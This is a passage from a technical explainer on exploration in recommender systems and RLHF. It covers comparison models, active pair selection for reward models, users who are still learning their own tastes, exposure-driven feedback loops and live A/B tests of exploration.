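| Çapan and colleagues' model | 43% | 24% | 33% |

The first model counts all 15 choices against the third option. In the second model, the third option keeps its starting estimate and ranks above the second option, so a system that offers its top two options would include it next. A song new to the catalogue is protected in the same way.

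The protection ends once the system has shown an option. Suppose the listener chooses option 1 over option 5 ten times, then chooses option 5 over option 2 once. The model then rates option 2 as very poor because it lost to option 5, which had lost ten times, even though that one choice may have been a whim. Çapan and colleagues therefore combine the model with Thompson sampling. They offer the options that rank highest in one draw from the posterior, which gives rarely shown options another chance.

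In simulations with 50 options and sets of five, this method had lower regret over 10,000 rounds than TopRank, an established ranking method. With pairs, it also beat double Thompson sampling on average, even when preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), though its results varied widely between runs. It learned faster with larger sets. The simulated users always considered every option shown, but a real person might look at only the first two songs in a list of five, and the model would wrongly count the other three as rejected.

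### Questions and trials

A system can also ask directly, "Would you enjoy B?" Answering takes a few seconds instead of an evening of listening. A question can also cover options that the system must never try, like the dish with nuts. But answering still takes some thought, and Viappiani and Boutilier point out that people often construct their preferences while making a decision rather than already having them. For a genre the listener hardly knows, the answer is a prediction that may rest on the genre's name, its reputation or one bad song years ago.

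An example with invented figures shows how this limits the value of asking. Half of all listeners would enjoy B on 80% of evenings, and the other half on 40%. Before trying B, 60% of the first group say they would like it, as do 40% of the second. One enjoyable trial raises the chance that a listener belongs to the first group from 50% to 67%, and one bad trial lowers it to 25%. A "yes" raises it only to 60%, and a "no" lowers it only to 40%. Four in ten of the people who say no would therefore enjoy B on most evenings, but a system that never offered it to them would get no evidence of this.

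Repetition widens the difference, because four good evenings out of five raise the chance to 84%, but asking the question five times will probably produce the same answer each time. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, similarly think paid raters are unlikely to contradict themselves when they see the same comparison again. A system that treated five identical refusals as independent evidence would put the listener's chance of liking B at 12%, when it should still be 40%.

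Questions are therefore well suited to learning people's preferences among things they have already tried, and the limits the system must stay within. For unfamiliar options, questions are more useful for deciding what to try first than what to rule out.

### Comparisons in the training of language models

The largest use of comparison feedback is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful. The model generates two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, which scores answers so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. They then train the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of answer y to prompt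 x is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref is the original model's probability, r is the score, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The penalty does not necessarily prevent the model from adopting a rare style of answer. With β = 0.1, a style that the original model uses once in 10,000 tries would rise to 69% probability if it scored one point more than all the others. But the reward model first has to learn to give it that score from raters' choices, and raters would see a style this rare only about four times in 20,000 pairs sampled from the original model.

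Developers often collect comparisons in several rounds, each time sampling answers from the latest version of the model. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, name Claude and the Llama models as examples. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this kind of sampling passive exploration, because the only variety comes from the language model's randomness. Using several rounds helps, since each round changes which answers are likely. But if the best answer is very improbable, passive sampling may never produce it, and training can settle on the best of the common answers.

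Dwaracherla and colleagues gave some of the first evidence that active exploration reduces the number of comparisons needed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 candidate answers, and an exploration rule chose two of them to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the raters. The researchers tested four rules:

- Passive exploration took two answers directly from the language model.
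- Boltzmann exploration, or softmax, used only the estimated scores.
- Infomax chose the pair whose result was most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling drew two plausible reward models from an ensemble of ten and took the favourite of each. If both draws gave the same answer, it drew again, since comparing an answer with itself reveals nothing.

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with only about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it also used comparisons to refine its estimates of answers that were already likely to be poor.

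On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, double Thompson sampling predicted that the second would win, but its margin of error still allowed for the first, and its prediction eventually became correct. Boltzmann exploration still favoured the wrong answer after 40,000 comparisons. This is a single example that the researchers picked out, and the preference was slight, but the wrong belief persisted through the same mechanism that traps the greedy music assistant.

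In a later and larger study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (March 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. They updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the language model generated 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks estimated how likely each answer was to beat each of the others. The system then selected for comparison the pair whose estimates varied most across the networks.

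One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since choosing between them would reveal only a preference about wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extended the two curves and projected that a million choices would match offline training on a billion. That projection goes far beyond their data and holds only if the curves keep their shape. Exploration accounts for only part of the measured tenfold gain. The offline method took all its answers from the original model, and a version that updated continuously but chose its pairs at random also did much better than offline training.

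The rule for choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. It may have done better this time because the language model now improved during training, so fewer of the candidates were poor answers. In both studies, though, the system explored only answers the language model generated. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be among 16 candidates for about one prompt in 600.

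### Exploration bonuses and their corrections

Other researchers have tried to change what the language model generates. In 2024, several groups proposed applying optimism to RLHF by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the training objective. Later work found that some of these methods could fail to explore.

These methods can choose the wrong answers to compare. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) consider three possible answers, one of which is one point better than the other two. A method called VPO measures its uncertainty about each answer relative to a fixed mixture of answers, which here is mostly the best one. If the first comparison happens to leave out the best answer, the other two look promising because nobody has compared them with it. VPO then compares those two with each other, which does nothing to reduce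 that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, it keeps losing at least half a point per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the highest possible reward divided by β. If that ratio is 10, this lasts for about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new answers with the original model's has the opposite drawback. If the original answer scores 0 and two new ones score 10 and 8, both new ones beat it more than 99.9% of the time, so the results hardly distinguish them. If the new answers were compared with each other, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the latest model with one from the version just before it, so that the standard rises as the model improves. For a simplified problem with no prompts, they prove that the method's regret does not grow exponentially with any feature of the problem.

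The bonus can also fail to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li prove that its basic theoretical form has no effect on the final model under the usual penalty. Under some other penalties, it pushes the model towards answers that the original model already gives often. Earlier methods worked in practice because their code used approximations that departed from the theory. The corrected bonus is larger for answers that the model rarely gives. In tests with a Llama model, the best version won 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73.1% without a bonus.

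The gain was larger when good answers were rare. Li, Oh and Li trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. On three sets of test problems, the average share that it solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to 62.8%.

The most recent correction bases the bonus on which comparisons the system has already collected. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair by the difference ψ between the features of its two answers, and set the bonus in proportion to

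$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

where V summarises the differences in past comparisons. This is the same kind of term as in LinUCB, and it is large when past comparisons have not covered the way in which these two answers differ. After three rounds, the model won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model on new prompts, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier bonus and 72.5% with none. These differences are little larger than the margins of error. On programming problems of medium difficulty, where tests decided which answer was better, it solved 18.8% against 15.2% for the best earlier method, but on hard problems the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

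### Whose preferences the comparisons reveal

In all these experiments, a reward model or a program replaced human raters. Dwaracherla and colleagues say theirs is more like a pool of many raters than one person, since it gave the same answer to a repeated comparison only about 62% of the time. This kind of exploration is a faster way to learn what the pool prefers on average.

Exploring by asking people to choose between options can still leave an individual's preference hidden. If 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, the Bradley-Terry formula gives short answers a lead of ln 4, about 1.4 points. It treats the minority's choices as noise around one shared preference, and the trained model then gives everyone short answers. Better exploration reduces the reward model's uncertainty about this lead sooner, after which the system is less likely to ask about length again.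 To serve the other 20%, the reward model would need to account for who is choosing, and the system would have to explore separately for each person or group.

### Side-by-side answers in deployed assistants

Deployed assistants can collect comparisons from their own users. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Users know what they wanted the answer for, while a paid rater has to guess. But users may be in a hurry and pick whichever answer is quicker to read. They have also usually not asked to take part in a test, which raises the question of consent.

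A user's choice between two answers reveals very little about what they want if the answers differ only in wording, like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." But if one answer is long and the other short, or one challenges the user's plan and the other goes along with it, the choice can reveal a preference that the assistant had no reason to suspect.

The effect of a user's choice also depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer adds it to the data for a shared reward model, it is combined with everyone else's choices. If the developer stores it in the user's own profile, it could change the answers that user gets, but one person makes few such choices. Someone who prefers long answers 70% of the time would have to choose between a long and a short one about 24 times before the expected result differed significantly from chance at the usual 95% level.

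## Exploring with people who are still learning what they like

A listener who picks one genre over another is acting on what they currently believe about their own taste. People often learn their tastes much as the assistant does, by trying things and remembering how they went, so they can get stuck in a self-confirming loop of their own. An assistant that follows their choices then makes the same mistake. Most of the methods described so far don't account for this, because they assume that people's beliefs about their tastes are correct apart from random errors.

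### A strike on the London Underground

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the strike to test whether commuters already knew their best route. They used travel card records to identify 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day for four weeks, and on at least one of the strike days. If these people had all known their best route, they should have gone back to it when the stations reopened on 7 February.

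Of the 18,113 commuters, 6,946 had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. By 14 February, the share making a different journey than before the strike was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed route during the strike than among the rest.

Larcom and colleagues prefer this figure, but the group it describes partly selected itself, since people who readily change route during a strike may also do so at other times. Comparing people whose usual first or last station closed with everyone else largely avoids that problem and gives 2.6 points. That estimate is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group usually changed trains at a station that had closed. Three further comparisons, based on how unusual people's journey times were during the strike, give between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

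Lack of information seems to explain at least part of the effect. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters in the areas it distorts most were generally more likely to change their habits after the strike. The average saving was only about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey, but this includes the large majority who went back to their old route. The strike lengthened each journey by about four and a half minutes, or 18 minutes over the two days. Saving 40 seconds a day, the average commuter who had changed route made up the lost time in 27 working days.

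It is harder to say whether commuters had been experimenting too little or had sensibly decided that a trial wasn't worth the trouble. Larcom and colleagues valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. A well-informed commuter would pass up a trial only if one day on another route cost them more than that, which seems implausible. But the figure relies on another study's estimate of how much commuting reduces life satisfaction, and on the assumption that commuters expected the gain that the strike later revealed. Larcom, Rauch and Willems concluded more cautiously in the version published in 2017 under the same title that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

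An assistant that had watched these commuters before the strike would have seen ten identical journeys in a row and inferred a firm preference, even though some of the commuters were only following a habit.

### Avoiding what once went badly

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the human version of the loop the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People avoid what once went badly, so, like the greedy assistant, they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who try the disappointing option less often but don't avoid it entirely.

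*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested the effect with a computer game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and players had to learn which kinds were good to eat. Eating a good bean added ten units of energy and eating a bad one removed ten. A player who declined a bean learned nothing about it. After seeing each of 36 beans three times, the 88 players correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

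The bias came mostly from missing feedback, rather than from bad outcomes being more memorable. In a second experiment, Fazio and colleagues told half of the players what each declined bean would have done. The difference in learning between good and bad beans disappeared for these players but remained large for the others. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged some players to take more risks, partly by having them solve mazes in which an animal was looking for food. These players accepted 69% of the beans, compared with 56% for players whose mazes showed an animal escaping a predator, and they learned about good and bad beans more evenly.

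A second bias did not depend on the feedback. Players tended to assume that beans they had never seen were bad, and a new bean had to resemble a known good bean more closely to seem good than it had to resemble a known bad bean to seem bad. Even people who are well informed about what they have tried may therefore be too wary of unfamiliar options.

The trap can also arise when an option always gives the same result. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 people to collect honey from cartoon bees with four visible features, such as stripes or spots. Only bees with one particular combination of two of these features stung. Someone who noticed just one of the two would avoid half of the hives, including a third of the safe ones, and would never be stung again, so nothing would prompt them to look for a better rule.

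In a final test, people who had received feedback only on the hives they tried chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who had received feedback on every hive. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely. In simulations before the experiment, Rich and Gureckis had given one learner as much feedback as a trapped learner, but on randomly picked options. This learner did not get stuck, so the trap was caused by which options the trapped learner chose to try, rather than by how few it tried.

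People in these experiments did explore. In the first quarter of the bee game, those who could learn only by trying hives tried more of them than the others did. Rich and Gureckis also note that the simplest form of the hot stove effect, with one unpredictable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The effect is more robust when options have several features. In later experiments, reported in *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people still fell into the trap despite various measures meant to help them avoid it.

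### When the person suggests and the machine acts

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, turned this situation into a mathematical problem. In each round:

1. The person suggests an option, based on the options played so far and how much they enjoyed them.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and plays either that option or another one.
3. The person sees which option the assistant played and experiences the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

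In the ordinary bandit problem, the system explores to improve its own estimates. Here, a trial of B gives the person experience, which the assistant can learn about only from their later suggestions.

If the person already knows their tastes and only occasionally makes mistakes, the assistant can simply choose the option they have suggested most often. Its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Proposition 4 in the paper shows that the same rule can fail when the person is still learning.

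Suppose the listener knows that A pleases them on 60% of evenings and has tried B once, on a bad evening. Being greedy, they ask for A. Once A is also their most frequent request, the assistant plays it. The listener learns nothing about B and asks for A again, and each request makes the assistant more certain that they prefer A. Chan and colleagues prove that such a lock-in can happen with positive probability and then lasts forever.

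Proposition 2 gives a remedy. The assistant reserves a set of rounds Eₖ for each option k and plays

$$a_t = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } t \in E_k \\ i_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where iₜ is the person's most frequent suggestion so far. Each set Eₖ must go on for ever while taking up an ever smaller share of the rounds. The person then eventually gets enough experience of every option to judge it correctly, and the cost of the scheduled trials, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero. The proof requires the person to suggest the option with the best record so far more often than any other.

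For instance, the assistant could play B on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the listener asks for. A also needs a sparse schedule in case the listener comes to neglect it, but the following figures ignore that. If the first evening of B goes badly and the next four go typically, the listener's own average for B reaches 0.64 on evening 25, and they start asking for it. By then they have asked for A about 25 times, so B becomes their most frequent request only around evening 50. The schedule includes 31 evenings of B in the first thousand. A listener who likes B 20 percentage points less than A would like about six fewer of those thousand evenings because of the schedule.

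A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose someone follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, repeating the last option if they enjoyed it and switching otherwise. With the two genres, they would keep spending a third of their evenings on A and enjoy about 67 fewer evenings per thousand than if they always chose the better genre. But their next suggestion shows whether they enjoyed the last evening, because they ask for the same genre if they did and the other if they didn't. The assistant can therefore reconstruct every reward and use any bandit method, including the best one.

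Chan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across a dozen strategies, regret with help tended to be lower when a person's first few suggestions revealed more about the best option.

The assistant also needs a reasonable idea of how the person learns. The table shows how much the assistant's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

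| How the simulated person learns | Assistant models this correctly | Assistant assumes epsilon-greedy learning | Assistant assumes the person already knows their tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Optimism with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

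When the assistant assumed that the person already knew their tastes, its help did harm in four of the five cases. It was safer to assume that the person was an epsilon-greedy learner, which helped everyone except the near-optimal planner, who didn't need help. All these people were simulated, however, and nobody knows which of them is most like a real listener. A real person might also stop making honest suggestions after the assistant overruled a few of them.

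In another version, the assistant had to decide in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try the options evenly at first so that the person could get to know them, then to let the person choose while it watched, and finally to choose the option they seemed to prefer. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew their tastes skipped the first stage.

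### Building experience before ruling anything out

Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, reached a similar order of steps by proof. In their model, the system recommends one option at a time and sees only whether the person accepts it. The person keeps a range of plausible values for each option,

$$\hat{\mu}_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \ln(\rho n)}{n_i}}$$

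where μ̂ᵢ is their average enjoyment of option i, nᵢ is the number of times they have accepted it and n is the number of times they have accepted anything. A larger α makes them more willing to explore, and ρ allows their confidence to vary. They reject an option only if the top of its range lies at or below the bottom of another option's range.

Early rejections are the least reliable. Suppose a listener's enjoyment varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 1, B is better than A by 0.2 on average, and α and ρ are both 1. The listener has about a 3.5% chance of wrongly rejecting B after one evening of each, and practically no chance after 500 evenings of each.

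In the system that Yao and colleagues propose, early rejections therefore do not eliminate an option. In the first phase, the system recommends an option until the person rejects it, then moves on to the next. After the person has rejected every option, it starts again with the full list. This phase lasts until the person has accepted about (2K/δ)^(1/α) recommendations, where K is the number of options and δ is the risk of later discarding the best one. In the second phase, the system always recommends the option with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any option that the person rejects.

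With α = 1 and a 5% risk, the first phase takes 80 acceptances for two genres and 400 for ten. Reducing the risk to 0.5% takes ten times as many. A system that could observe the person's enjoyment directly would need less than twice as many trials for the same improvement, because the number grows with log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ, where δ is the risk. Yao and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no method can avoid the 1/δ growth. For someone with α = 2, who rejects things less readily, the first phase with two genres takes about nine acceptances, but the second phase takes longer.

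The first phase works in this model because people are assumed to become more careful about rejecting things as they gain experience. A real listener may instead become more set in their ways after 80 evenings, and their later rejections would then be no more reliable than their first ones.

A second paper, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, makes weaker assumptions about how the person learns. The system offers two options and sees which one the person picks. Each option has a list of features, a, and the person is gradually working out how much they care about each feature. Their error about an option in round t is at most of order

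$$t^{\gamma}\sqrt{a^{\top}V_t^{-1}a}$$

where Vₜ summarises the features of everything they have consumed so far. LinUCB uses the same square root as its bonus for uncertainty, but here it measures the person's own lack of experience. In the earlier example with three songs, a listener who had heard only the first song, ten times, could judge songs like it fairly well, but their opinion of songs like the third would be little better than a guess.

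These errors also don't cancel out like ordinary noise. If past recommendations favoured A, the listener knows little about B and may turn it down, so the system recommends more A and the listener keeps refusing B. Yao and colleagues call this a vicious circle. Their algorithm keeps a region of possible tastes and cuts part of it away after each choice that is reliable enough. Its regret over T rounds with d features is about d² × T^(1/2+γ), where γ lies between 0 and ½ and is higher for people who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. With γ near 0, a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average regret per round to about a tenth. With γ = ¼ it falls only to about a third, and with γ = ½ it does not fall at all.

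### When exposure changes the taste

These models all assume that a person has fixed tastes and gradually discovers them. But people also come to like some things because they encounter them often, which psychologists have called the mere-exposure effect since Robert Zajonc's work in 1968. In such cases, a trial changes the preference it is meant to measure.

Suppose a new listener starts with a 50% chance of enjoying either genre, A or B. Each time the assistant plays a genre, the listener's chance of enjoying it moves 2% of the remaining distance towards 90%. The assistant uses epsilon-greedy and plays its less favoured genre on 5% of evenings. If early luck leads the assistant to favour A, and it continues to do so, then after a thousand evenings the listener has heard A 950 times and enjoys it 90% of the time, but has heard B only 50 times and enjoys it 75% of the time.

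The assistant has explored, and its latest estimates may be accurate, but the listener now prefers A by 15 percentage points only because of chance early results. With a different start, they would have come to prefer B. Exploration corrects false beliefs about a listener's taste, but in this loop the recommendations also shape the taste itself.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied loops of this kind in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They call a system degenerate if the person's interests drift without limit from where they began. In their simulations, accurate predictions sped up the drift, because the system found the person's strongest interests sooner and kept recommending items that matched them. Continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items slowed the drift.

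*Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) reports a more discouraging result for exploration. In its simulations, none of four bandit methods, including Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, stopped recommendations from narrowing to a few items. Random variation in the person's interests did not prevent the loop either. A fixed chance that the interests would return to their starting point did limit it, but a designer has little control over that because it depends on how people's interests change outside the system.

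In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook (2021) modelled the same process, with people drifting towards what the system recommends and the system then adapting to their new preferences. They also ran an experiment on a large video service, where showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that giving people more of what they respond to isn't always best, even for the company. But engagement is not the same as enjoyment, and the experiment did not directly measure whether anyone's taste had changed.

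In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) study what a system can achieve when its recommendations shape people's choices. In each round, the system offers a short menu from a longer list, and the chance that the person picks each item depends on what they have picked before. The system tries to maximise its reward while keeping the person's choices varied, as measured by entropy. With two genres, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 95% to 5% split has 0.29 bits. A minimum of 0.8 bits, for example, would rule out the listener's history in the example above.

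Agarwal and Brown's method requires preferences to be locally learnable, meaning that the system can work out how someone would respond after any history by observing them in a small range of histories. The system can then learn how a long run of one kind of music would change a listener's preferences without playing it to them. Under this condition, regret compared with a suitable set of varied patterns grows at about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so average regret per round shrinks slowly towards zero. They also prove that the problem can become intractable without such a condition. It is an open question whether real tastes meet it, and it seems least likely for tastes that change suddenly, as when someone dislikes opera for years and then loves it after one performance.

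### Discovered or created

If trying something can make a person like it, someone who enjoys B after 50 evenings of it did not necessarily have a hidden preference for it beforehand.

In the example, the listener was always disposed to enjoy either genre after enough exposure. Even if the trials revealed this disposition towards B, it is not a reason to develop a taste for one genre rather than the other, and it does not justify the claim that the system found out what the listener really wanted. Still, many acquired tastes, such as those for coffee and olives, develop from a disposition like this, and people are often glad to have acquired them.

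Regret is also no longer well defined, because the best option's average reward now depends on what the system has played. Always playing A or always playing B produces no regret if we measure it by the listener's tastes on the first evening. If we use their tastes after a thousand evenings of mostly A, each evening of B means 0.15 fewer liked evenings. We have to choose which tastes to use before we can calculate regret, and we can't make that choice from the data.

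Observations can still help distinguish discovering a taste from creating one, and the first few trials give the clearest evidence. If the listener already liked B, they should enjoy it at once, and only their willingness to choose it should grow as they find out that they like it. If exposure created the liking, their enjoyment should start lower and rise with each trial. The assistant should pick the B songs at random for this test, because enjoyment would also rise if the assistant were just getting better at picking songs the listener likes.

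The London commuters look more like a case of discovery. Two days is a short time to form a new habit, and the new route saved travel time whether or not anyone came to like it. After the strike, one commuter alternated between the old and new routes before settling on the new one, as someone comparing them might. The bean game, unlike music, had an outside standard. The researchers fixed the value of each bean, so a player who changed their mind about one could only be discovering something or making a mistake.

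A service with many listeners can run a stronger test by randomly assigning how often each one hears B. Some hear it five times and others 50 times, and then all rate the same new songs. If B was a hidden preference, both groups should like the songs about equally, but if exposure created the preference, the second group should like them more. The assignment has to be random because people who enjoy B would otherwise hear more of it. A third group could hear another genre 50 times. If they came to like it as much as the second group liked B, exposure would be a better explanation than anything special about B.

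The service could also stop playing B for a few months and then offer it again. If the listener's liking has faded, it probably depended on the exposure. Continued liking is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a taste created by exposure can also be permanent.

These tests have little power for a single listener. In the example, the listener should enjoy B about 13 percentage points more often in the last 25 of the 50 trials than in the first 25, but the standard error of that difference is also about 13 points. Averaging over a hundred listeners with the same pattern would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points, enough to show clearly that exposure raises liking on average. The assistant still would not know how much of any one listener's enjoyment came from existing taste and how much from the exposure, since nobody can hear B both five times and 50 times from the same starting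 point.

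## What exploration has revealed in live systems

A service with millions of users can run experiments that are impossible with a single listener, and several companies have published results from live traffic since 2021. They usually use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current system or a changed one and compare the two groups' behaviour. These tests tend to understate the benefit of exploration.

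### Why an ordinary A/B test understates the benefit

Exploration can worsen results at first and improve them only later, once the system has learned from it. In the two-genre example, epsilon-greedy does slightly worse than the greedy rule over the first 100 evenings but loses only half as much over a thousand, so a 100-evening test would wrongly favour the greedy rule.

The two groups also share what the system learns. If the exploring group shows that a neglected song is good, the system can start recommending it to the control group, because both groups use the same catalogue and training data. The control group then benefits from exploration without receiving the weaker recommendations it involves. The exploring group is often only 1% to 5% of traffic, which is too small to improve the shared model much.

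Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, designed experiments to get around these problems on one of the largest short-video platforms. Their main design randomly assigns both users and videos to control or exploration groups, keeping each creator's videos together. Users see only the videos in their own group. Each group must have the same share of users and videos, for example 5% of each, because exploration by 5% of users would hardly change the whole catalogue.

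The control group used the existing system, which did not explore deliberately. For the other group, the researchers reserved some slots for new videos and videos with few positive interactions. Once a video had a set number of positive interactions, it could no longer appear in those slots. The researchers counted only the interactions a video received after that point, when the reserved slots no longer helped it.

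| Positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The three-month increase stayed at about 50% even at the higher thresholds, which suggests that exploration did not mainly help mediocre videos. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that went on to succeed.

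### From more videos to more satisfied users

Users may be no better off when more videos succeed, since the extra interactions may have moved from other videos. Su and colleagues therefore ran a four-week test in which they hid a random share of the videos from some users. The hidden videos differed from user to user but stayed the same for each user throughout the test. They also nominated more candidates at the first stage, so that the ranking model had as many to choose from as before.

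The number of satisfied daily active users fell. This measure counts the people who, on a given day, have an interaction on the platform that a model based on satisfaction surveys predicts they found satisfying. The drop grew over the four weeks and increased roughly linearly with the number of videos missing. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that enlarging the pool of successful videos would raise satisfaction. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they removed videos at random rather than removing the ones that exploration had found, and they acknowledge that the benefit of adding more could level off.

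In a third design, the two groups shared the catalogue but not the training data. One model learned only from users of the exploring system and the other only from users of the existing one. The researchers then tested both models without any exploration, so only the data differed. The model trained on the exploration data produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

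Splitting the catalogue is hard to do routinely. *PinEqualizer* (2026), from the image-sharing site Pinterest, argues that restricting people to a small part of the catalogue makes their experience worse and limits how many tests can run at once. Pinterest instead withholds fresh content from one group for a long period and removes the same amount of content at random from another. It found that the long-term gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration.

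### The neural linear bandit

Reserved slots are a blunt instrument, so Su and colleagues also tested a neural linear bandit, a form of Thompson sampling that fits into an existing ranking system. It works as follows:

1. The usual neural network takes in features of a user and a video. Its last layer turns them into a list of 128 numbers, φ, from which it predicts whether the user will complete the video.
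2. For every training example, the system adds φφᵀ to a matrix, Σ, much as LinUCB does.
3. When a user arrives, the system calculates an uncertainty for each candidate video. This is large if the training data contain few similar cases.
4. It draws a score, s, from a normal distribution centred on the network's own prediction:

$$s \sim N\left(\phi^{\top}\hat{\beta},\; \sigma^{2}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi\right)$$

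5. It converts each score into a probability and ranks the videos from highest to lowest.

Here β̂ holds the weights of the network's final step, and σ² sets the amount of exploration. The researchers chose σ² = 10, which made the uncertainty about as large as the disagreement among five separately trained models. Inverting Σ is slow, so the system does it only once per training run.

In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, users had positive interactions with 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily active users also rose. When the researchers split the catalogue as well, the number of videos passing 100 interactions within seven days rose by 5.33%, and the number passing 1,000 rose by 5.66%. The much larger increases in the table came from reserving slots, not from this algorithm.

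### New items and hidden preferences

Exploration can find a good item that nobody had seen or a taste that a person had not shown. Most of the figures from Su and colleagues concern the first kind of discovery. Exploration may bring a new football video to a million people, but it reveals nothing new about their tastes if the system already predicted that they liked football.

The 1.25% rise in the number of topics users engaged with is the most direct evidence about hidden preferences, but it is still indirect because the count includes any topics they had liked before the test. For someone who engages with 20 topics, the rise would amount to a quarter of a topic.

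The algorithm's uncertainty also depended mostly on the video. It had a correlation of −0.35 with the video's age and −0.26 with its popularity, but only 0.02 with how active the user was. The algorithm therefore explored more with new and obscure videos, but not with people it had little data on. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) likewise reports a 10% larger pool of recommendable items with 20% fewer exploratory showings. That is an improvement in finding good items, and it does not necessarily reveal anyone's tastes.

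### Rewarding the discovery of new interests

An earlier Google study aimed directly at users' interests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, started from a system that learns to recommend items with high total reward over time. They multiplied the reward whenever a recommendation led a user to enjoy a new topic:

$$R' = \begin{cases} c \cdot R & \text{if the user enjoyed an item from a new topic} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

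In the live test, c was 4. An unfamiliar item that the user ignored earned nothing, because four times zero is still zero. For comparison, the researchers also tried a version that simply made recommendations more random. They first compared the methods on past data:

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| More random recommendations | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
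| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that the user liked and that came from a topic new to them. The two changes made recommendations equally diverse, but only the bonus increased serendipity.

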